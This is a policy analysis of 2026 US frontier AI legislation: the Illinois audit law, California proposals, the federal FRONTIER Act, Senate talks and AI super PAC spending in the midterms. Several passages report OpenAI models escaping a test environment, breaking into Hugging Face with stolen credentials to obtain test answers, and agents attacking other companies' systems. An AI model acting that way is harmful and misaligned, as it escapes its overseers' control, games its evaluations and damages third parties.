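Alarm about what AI could do had grown. Anthropic had said its Mythos model was too dangerous as a cyberweapon to release to the public, and Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, alluded to it at the signing in July. He said the harms were not theoretical, citing an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting. Mythos had already led some of Trump's officials to reconsider government testing, so it worried people in both parties regardless of what opponents of regulation did.

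Mythos can't be the reason Illinois had a frontier bill, because similar legislation was already moving there in 2025. It could help explain why SB 315 passed within two weeks of its announcement with only five votes against, even though a Republican president had told states to leave AI alone. All five votes came from Republican senators.

Public opinion probably also made voting against the bill less attractive. Transformer's mid-May edition cited two polls showing overwhelming support for mandatory safety testing, published at about the time the new version of SB 315 appeared. The polls are imperfect evidence of support for this law, which requires an audit of promises but no particular test of a model. They also don't show that people wanted their state to act because Congress had not, since voters frightened of AI could have supported testing even if Congress had been writing its own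 law.

The companies' positions are the explanation that best fits the difference between Illinois and New York. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, and Anthropic had doubts about the original RAISE Act. In Illinois both supported the bill, so legislators could answer the trade groups by pointing to two of the companies that would have to pay for the audits. But the two states also had different governors, and the Illinois vote came after Mythos. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of the companies, the governors and the new model.

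Federal inaction indirectly helped the Illinois audits, because OpenAI turned to the states after failing to get the national standard it wanted from Congress. This supports Hashim's argument better than anything the sponsors said about Congress, because it shows a powerful company changing its behavior. However, opponents of regulation were only partly responsible for the gap in federal law that led OpenAI to do this.

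Safety advocates would probably have asked for audits anyway. A policy group convened by Newsom recommended outside audits in 2025. When New York finished its law without an audit requirement, MultiState expected advocates to push for one in later legislation. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits could return in California under its next governor. At the Illinois signing, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project described the next step, in which outsiders would also judge whether a model is ready for release.

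### California after the AI escapes

Illinois's law did not lead many other states to pass similar ones in the rest of 2026. On 22 October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described three states as having frontier laws: California, New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reported similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

California did add to its rules, modestly at first. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September, gives the state until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations. No developer has to hire one, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. The Senate approved the final version 37–0. When Newsom signed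 it, McNerney blamed Washington but also said that "just this week" people had learned that the most powerful AI systems posed real threats to humanity.

Nine days later Newsom went much further, ordering state agencies to recommend changes to California law, including outside evaluation of models, independent verification of safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems in an emergency. He had rejected a kill switch in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047. Kuang attributes the reversal to growing public alarm. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans".

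Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the 18 November report containing the agencies' recommendations. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies instead of letting them choose their own. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Developers can satisfy SB 53 or SB 315 by keeping promises they wrote themselves, so these rules would be a much larger change than the Illinois audits. They were still only proposals that the legislature would have to enact.

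The escapes and the alarm that followed explain Newsom's change of mind better than federal inaction does, because Congress had been just as inactive when he vetoed SB 1047. They also fit Hashim's passing remark that states raise the bar "as models get more powerful". Still, Newsom introduced the recommendations by condemning the federal government's "reckless failure" to oversee AI, which Hashim could reasonably cite as the pattern he predicted. Federal inaction helped direct the pressure for regulation to the states. If a national law had already required outside testing and included a shutdown power, frightened Californians would have had some protection and Newsom would have had less reason to propose his own law.

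## Did state laws change what Congress proposed?

Transformer reported on 29 May 2026 that Representative Jay Obernolte was open to making AI developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but apparently not to making them meet safety standards. Hashim predicted that, after Illinois acted, disclosure would no longer be enough to secure preemption and any federal deal would have to include outside audits.

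Six days later Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that included audits, and in July they introduced a bill with two kinds of outside review. Hashim was right about what these proposals would contain, but it is much less clear that Illinois was the reason for the audits. The two members had been negotiating for months, and their draft went further than anything Illinois had passed.

### The Great American AI Act

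Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, which lets sponsors gather comments before they formally introduce a bill. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists four other supporters, two from each party. The 269-page draft covered layoffs, AI literacy and fraud as well as safety. It would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing body, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. CAISI's appropriation at the time was $15 million.

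The draft's safety rules for large developers began with what states already required. A company with revenue above $500 million in the previous year would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by CAISI. Every six months the IVO would check whether the company was obeying the law and judge whether its precautions were good enough. Illinois requires only the compliance check. Transformer called the IVO section the best part of the draft.

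In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-made images. It uses "federalize" rather than "preempt" for the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself makes no such distinction. Either way, Illinois could not have enforced SB 315, although its attorney general could have enforced the federal version.

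Safety groups objected mainly to this trade. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

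### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The July bill made both changes. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the draft's rules on frontier models and leaves out most of the rest, including the money for CAISI and the protection for whistleblowers. The same six members introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would write the detailed rules and license the IVOs.

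Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the under secretary about serious incidents. Heavier duties depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months and including affiliates:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year and register its owners with the government.
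- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must do all of this and also hire an IVO to assess whether its precautions are adequate.

Because the federal bill counts AI spending, it would cover some companies that Illinois's SB 315 would not. A lab that has spent $3 billion on AI but earned only $100 million in three years would need an auditor under the federal bill but not under SB 315. A company with $600 million in revenue last year and $900 million of AI spending over three years would need one only under SB 315. A lab with several billion dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell would not need an auditor under either, however dangerous its models were.

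The bill's computing threshold has the same problem as the states'. Its duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic reported in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below that line. The under secretary must review the thresholds every two years and consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, which would be a reason to lower the computing threshold. But the bill lets the under secretary only raise it.

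### The two reviews

The compliance audit follows the Illinois one very closely, including its yearly schedule, its ban on financial ties between developer and auditor, and what the auditor's report must contain.

The federal audit would be more demanding than Illinois's because the FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to set a minimum standard for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment, while Illinois sets none. The audit would still measure a company against its own promises, but those promises would have to meet the minimum standard.

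The adequacy assessment goes further and would work as follows:

1. An organization applies for a licence. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining how it would judge a developer's precautions.
2. A very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted documents, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The report identifies weaknesses and recommends corrections.
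4. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about them.
5. The IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the under secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If something changes between reports, such as a model showing a new ability, and the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

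The IVO judges whether precautions achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A model with some chance of causing a disaster could therefore pass if its benefits were large enough. The bill gives no method for weighing, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered pandemic. Each IVO would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

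If a company promised to consult outside biologists only "where appropriate" and then consulted none, an Illinois auditor would have no violation to report. But an IVO could report that the framework was inadequate and recommend that biologists test every new model for its ability to help someone make a virus. The company would have to answer within two weeks.

A developer could apparently respond to an IVO's recommendations by saying that it will do nothing. Trahan's aide had said in June that the bill would make the recommendations binding, but the text that Trahan and Obernolte introduced does not clearly do this. It requires a developer to describe its response and sets penalties for failing to report, but does not expressly require the developer to adopt the recommendations. One clause protects an IVO from losing its licence when a dangerous model results from the developer's "failure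 to implement such corrective actions". The under secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might close the gap.

There is also no deadline for licensing the first IVO. A very large developer would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the under secretary licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. If no organization qualified for a licence, the adequacy assessments would never start. The compliance audits would still begin a year after enactment, because they don't require a licensed auditor.

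### Fines and emergency orders

A developer that broke the reporting or audit rules could be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate violation. A developer that went 30 days without publishing a framework could therefore be fined up to $30 million. The US attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

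The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is the bill's strongest power, and none of the three state laws has an equivalent. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Defying an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day and, for people who did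 so wilfully, up to ten years in prison.

This procedure would also restrain the government, because no federal official, including the president, could use any other procedure to limit a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would matter to critics of the Trump administration's informal methods. In August, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) announced a letter in which five Democratic senators called the administration's oversight of new models unpredictable and its standards for judging them opaque.

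### Which state laws section 9 would override

Section 9 forbids states and cities to "adopt or enforce" laws that put new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their laws protecting minors, and control over their own governments' use of AI. The clause has no end date.

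The sponsors clearly meant the clause to cover duties already in state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the clause targets. Illinois could still argue that its existing duties are not "new". Parts of the three laws would probably survive in any case. Whistleblower protection is not among the three subjects, so Illinois could keep protecting employees who report dangers. California's law on training-data summaries, which the June draft would have blocked, also seems safe unless a court decided that the summaries concerned catastrophic risk.

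The clause might also allow some rules stricter than those it overrides. None of the three subjects covers a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, which New York's legislature passed in 2025 and later gave up, or the shutdown power that California agencies recommended in November 2026. A developer could still argue that such a state power conflicted with the federal one, and a court might agree. As worded, though, the bill would end the Illinois audits and might let California order a company to switch off a model.

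*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on the bill, raised a different problem. The preemption doesn't depend on the federal duties meant to replace the state ones. If a company persuaded a court to strike down the federal disclosure rules, the bar on state disclosure laws would remain, and nobody could require disclosure. The post noted that one extra sentence in the bill would prevent this.

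The table compares both federal texts with the Illinois act. Details of the June draft come mainly from the Future of Privacy Forum and Trahan's office.

| Provision | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that need a compliance audit | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
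| Compliance audit | Every year, from 2028 | Every six months, by a licensed IVO | Every year, by an auditor who needs no licence |
| Adequacy assessment | No | Every six months | At least every six months, for very large developers only |
| Minimum standards for safety frameworks | No | Commerce Department may set them | Commerce Department must set them |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
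| Whistleblower protection | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Power to halt a model | No | None named by Future of Privacy Forum | Yes |
| Laws it overrides | City and county rules on frontier models | State laws on model development, for three years | State laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

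### The draft was too early to be a reaction to Illinois

Hashim's account holds only if the state laws came before the federal concessions. The June draft appeared eight days after the Illinois House passed SB 315 and only three weeks after the first public version of the Illinois audit rule. Staff could have added a short audit clause in that time, but a licensing system for a new kind of organization, with rules on access, reporting and conflicts of interest, takes longer to negotiate between two parties. Obernolte had probably accepted some form of outside review before Illinois voted, and Hashim's description of his position was probably out of date when it appeared.

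IVOs did not come from SB 315 either, since it has no such bodies. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to hire one. Several states had taken up versions of the idea by 2026. Connecticut had a pilot programme for IVOs. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Virginia's legislature considered a licensing system much like the one in the June draft, but instead passed a law telling a state commission to study it. The states therefore influenced the draft's most ambitious section, but mainly through experiments that placed few duties on anyone.

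Ordinary compliance audits also predated the Illinois rule, since California's SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE bill had both included them. Members of Congress who wanted an audit rule therefore had several to choose from. The reason to think Illinois's had special influence is that it was about to become law.

Another source of the preemption clause was the White House, which in March had asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The June draft drew nearly the same line between developing a model and using one, but it imposed binding duties on developers instead of the light national standard that the White House preferred.

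### Better evidence in the July bill

Comparing the two federal texts strengthens the case for Illinois's influence. In June, the Future of Privacy Forum listed several differences between the draft and the state frontier laws, and by July the sponsors had removed most of them. They cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to the 72 hours used in New York and Illinois, and added the ownership filings that those two states require. They also copied the states in limiting "catastrophic risk" to harm from a single incident and in treating a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident.

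The clearest sign of state influence is the change to the audit. The June draft required one licensed IVO to check both compliance and adequacy. The July bill split that work in two, and the compliance half follows the Illinois act, SB 315, almost clause by clause, including the experience an auditor needs and the developer's right to forbid note-taking. Illinois lawmakers had added those two rules only in May. Governor Pritzker signed the act on 6 July, about two weeks before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the July bill.

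This is good evidence that someone had the Illinois text at hand, but it doesn't show who. A safety group or a company that helped write the Illinois amendments could have offered the same language to Congress.

The sponsors acknowledged borrowing from the states, but they did not say in any published statement that Illinois made them accept audits. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an op-ed published with the draft, Obernolte and Trahan named California, New York and Illinois as states that had moved ahead on matters including auditing, and wrote that many of those efforts "reflect serious work". Of the three states' laws, only Illinois's required frontier audits. Trahan's office was more direct, listing SB 315 among the laws the draft would turn into national standards. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)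 concluded from the text that the safety sections "borrow heavily" from the three states and that SB 315 was the closest parallel to the IVO rules.

Two days before the draft appeared, OpenAI published a blueprint that pushed in the same direction. In the words of the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it "codifies recent and pending state laws", including SB 315, and then preempts the states. It must have been easier for a Republican like Obernolte to support audits when the best-known company that would have to pay for them was also asking for them.

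### Did stronger state laws raise the price?

Hashim argued that advocates would reject weak federal terms to keep the better terms that states had given them. That claim goes further than saying Congress copied state laws, which it could do for convenience without anyone having bargained for stronger terms.

Steinhauser's objection to the June draft follows this reasoning, since he compared the federal offer with existing state laws. But the state laws he called better covered child safety and consumer protection. He did not mention the Illinois audits, which would not have helped his case because the draft offered stronger ones. State laws did improve the advocates' fallback, though in June the ones that mattered seem to have been outside frontier safety.

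The July bill included concessions on that point, limiting preemption to three subjects and expressly protecting state laws for minors. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, crediting researchers, experts and civil society advocates for the improvements. This is the clearest sign that objections based on state laws changed the federal terms.

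Other changes went against the advocates. Preemption had been due to end after three years, which Trahan's office had presented as a way to force Congress to stay involved, but the July bill made it permanent. The bill also limited the adequacy assessment to very large developers and dropped the whistleblower protection. If stronger state laws had simply given advocates more bargaining power, they should have been able to keep the end date, which would have let states start raising standards again.

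The important fact for Hashim's prediction is that several groups turned down a draft that included audits. Whether they should accept such a trade is a separate question. "Table stakes" are what a player must put down to join a game, and in June audits were enough to start a negotiation but far from enough to complete it.

### The executive order and the escaped models

Trump's order on voluntary testing of frontier models, signed on 2 June, could also explain why members of Congress were proposing stricter rules. The draft came out two days later, too soon for the order to have shaped its text, but the order may have made it safer for Republicans to put their names to an AI safety bill. In their op-ed, Obernolte and Trahan described the order as an important step that left many people asking whether the law could keep up.

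The second event was more alarming. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, had broken out of a test environment. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes the sequence. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and were not supposed to have internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in software that fetched code packages for them, and used it to get online. They worked out that Hugging Face probably held the answers to the test, then broke into its systems with stolen credentials and further attacks. Nobody had told them to do any of this. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and began to contain it before learning that OpenAI was responsible.

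The sponsors used the incident to argue for their bill. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said it was the kind of event that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that it could be the first in a series of worsening accidents (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). The bill was relevant to the incident because it treats loss of control over a frontier model as reportable even if nobody gets hurt. Under the Illinois act, an escape that injured nobody would probably be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

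Yet the incident can't explain much of what the bill contains. The printed text is time-stamped 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, which left too little time to draft 74 pages in response. The June draft had already dropped the requirement that an incident cause harm. A month after the disclosure, one of the sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, was still trying to make the bill address the escape. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that he wanted to add language on containing models and have a committee take up the bill in September.

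The escape did lead to tougher proposals elsewhere. On the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down or shut off their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do it, according to Lieu's office (*House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). No state law in force had such a rule for Congress to match.

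### The Senate talks and the end of the session

The Senate negotiations are a harder test of Hashim's prediction because the reported terms did not follow the Illinois model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

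Cruz led the Senate push for the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules in return. Fifteen months later he was discussing whether the federal government should be able to stop a product launch. That supports Hashim's broader claim that preemption now required more in return. But the terms went so far beyond what states had enacted that state laws can't be the whole reason. Cruz described his aim as dealing with catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, and the talks became public less than two months after the Hugging Face attack.

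The reported terms did not include outside audits. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would verify and test their models, and the negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Such a law could be stricter than SB 315 without requiring private audits. Hashim would then have been right about the direction of federal terms but wrong about the minimum.

None of these proposals moved quickly. After the June draft, Transformer reported that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections. It also reported that Republican leaders in the House were sceptical and that some senior Republicans thought the preemption too narrow. The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia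 Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). That month, IAPP thought Congress was unlikely to pass any AI safety law before the November elections.

In the Senate, Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September he said there might be another session. The three negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

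By early December, Congress had enacted neither the FRONTIER Act nor a Senate counterpart. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress under different control. The first parts of SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

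## What did the 2026 elections do to each side's position?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. Opponents of AI regulation had spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign and came out of it weaker, though mostly because of a national swing to the Democrats that had little to do with AI.

Campaign money could have helped them by electing members who favoured preemption or by making other candidates afraid to support AI laws.

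### Leading the Future and Public First

Most of the money on this side went through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Citation Needed's tracker *Leading the Future*, which uses Federal Election Commission filings, counts $75.1 million raised by the lead committee, nearly all of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million.

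The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. The network copied this arrangement from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it.

Leading the Future also has an advocacy arm, Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns against stricter AI rules and doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer reported that it expressed support for Illinois's SB 315 in late May, after the bill had passed. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, had opposed the bill. An OpenAI researcher called Build American AI's endorsement "a possible sign of improvement", but it came too late to affect the vote, and the group gave up nothing by making it.

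Public First formed in response to Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads Public First's Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads its Republican arm. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to the parent nonprofit, Public First Action. A spokesman said the gift was only for educating the public about AI policy, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to one of the network's super PACs (Transformer's *Public First* lists the donors).

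Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Like Build American AI, it doesn't disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the group for keeping its donors secret while demanding openness from AI companies.

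The two networks are closer on preemption than their rivalry suggests. In a statement quoted by the public radio station WYSU (2026), Anthropic said that Public First Action opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". That wording would allow Congress to override state laws if it provided such safeguards. Leading the Future also wants Congress to override them, so the two networks disagree mainly about how strong the federal safeguards must be.

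By 22 November, Leading the Future had spent $37.3 million for or against candidates in 50 races. The Public First network had spent $23.3 million on 14 races by 22 October, including $16 million from its Democratic arm, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* puts that arm's spending at $18.5 million by 1 December, so the network's total is probably close to $26 million. These sums exclude general advertising about AI that names no candidate.

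### The fight over Alex Bores

Both networks spent more on the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District than on any other contest. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, was running for the open House seat. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $13.2 million (about $15 million by Stan's figure) to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

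The candidate Leading the Future had spent money to defeat lost, but Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. The seat itself was probably not the main goal. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little influence on AI law, and she thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

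Other candidates could conclude from the race that writing a state AI law might bring $8 million of attacks, but also even more money in support. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. He had lost, so he had a reason to look for some good in the result. Still, a campaign meant to make politicians avoid the subject had helped make it prominent in a race in which both leading candidates ran as supporters of AI safety.

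Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for a House seat in San Francisco, but Leading the Future did not target him on this scale. His race is not among the eight that received most of the network's money, which means the network spent less than $1 million there. It was therefore a much weaker test of the strategy than Bores's race.

### Second thoughts at OpenAI

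OpenAI had said that it did not direct Leading the Future. But Transformer reported in May that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of public affairs, had told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way".

Brockman had been expected to give another $25 million. Around the start of October, he told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to do so and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

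The Brockmans had supplied a third of the lead committee's money, so without them it would depend almost entirely on Andreessen and Horowitz. Brockman's decision came a month before the election, so the result can't explain it. The decision fits OpenAI's growing acceptance of binding rules, but Brockman described the problem as a distraction, not a disagreement with the network's aims.

### The races in November

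Leading the Future mostly stayed out of close general-election races. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. By late October, only 5 percent of all direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to close general-election races, according to Intercept figures cited by Bot Mutiny.

Spending on safe seats rewards allies and raises a super PAC's win rate. According to White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in about 92 percent of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. An overall win rate for Leading the Future would be misleading for the same reason.

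The table lists the larger or more informative campaign expenditures. The amounts come mainly from Citation Needed, and most of the November results come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Ritchie Torres's result comes from White's *Election results*, and the Illinois primary results come from Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules.

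| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.2 million against Alex Bores; Public First, $13.2 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Illinois 2nd, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
| Illinois 8th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $1.1 million for Melissa Bean | Bean won |
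| New York 15th | Leading the Future, $1.1 million for Ritchie Torres (D) | Torres won a safe seat |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout was nominated, then lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques was nominated, then lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |

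Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was not much better than the industry's. Bores, the candidate it backed most heavily, lost, and so did Marques, whom it also supported. Colorado was a clearer success, but the incumbent it opposed there was a Republican in a competitive seat in a very good year for Democrats.

AI money is most likely to have done harm in the South Carolina race. Leading the Future set up a new committee, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres, the large computing sites that run AI. The committee spent all of its $2.5 million on Graham, according to Transformer's *Building the Future*, and began running ads only in mid-October. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won, and on the same day voters around the country rejected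 data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

In other races, many voters may not have known that AI was involved. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an American Mission ad that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Think Big, the same network's Democratic arm, told Utah voters that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA" (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). Gober won the nomination, but voters persuaded by that ad were not expressing a view on preemption.

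### How much of the swing was about AI?

The Senate results suggest that Democrats would have won without help from the AI fight. They took Republican-held seats in Texas, where White lists crypto spending but none from AI groups, and in Kansas, where AI groups had spent only $81,000. They also won in Ohio, Iowa and Maine. A swing large enough to carry Kansas would probably have decided the House races in North Carolina and Colorado too, whatever the super PACs did. The same swing may even explain the result in South Carolina.

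Reports of a defeat for technology money also combine two industries, crypto and AI. White found that their super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But crypto groups had spent $170.5 million by election day and AI groups $79 million, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About $64 million of the crypto money went to one losing campaign in Ohio.

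Observers disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026) found that AI was rarely the main issue on the campaign trail. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives it more weight and reports that anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races. Both could be right, because an issue can decide a few close contests without dominating a national campaign. The ballot measures leave little doubt that voters were angry about data centres, but they reveal less about views on frontier models, since someone who votes against a data centre may have no opinion on whether AI developers need outside auditors.

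The super PACs' money had a clearer effect on their relations with the parties. By White's figures, AI groups spent $50.2 million to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans. The gap comes from the Bores primary, where money spent on either side counted as benefiting a Democrat, so it isn't evidence of a strong preference for the winning side. Without that race, the split is about $29 million for each party.

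Leading the Future on its own, by contrast, put nearly two-thirds of its money behind Republicans, excluding what it spent attacking Bores. It will still have some Democratic allies in the new Congress, including Torres, but it did not spend money to elect most of the majority it will face.

### What a Democratic Congress can do

Opponents of regulation have lost the route that brought them closest to preemption. In 2025, Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill they could pass without Democratic votes. From January, Democrats will decide which budget bills come to a vote and what leaders add to the annual defence bill. A Democrat will also replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Any law that overrides state laws will need Democratic support to reach a vote, as well as enough Democratic senators to end a filibuster.

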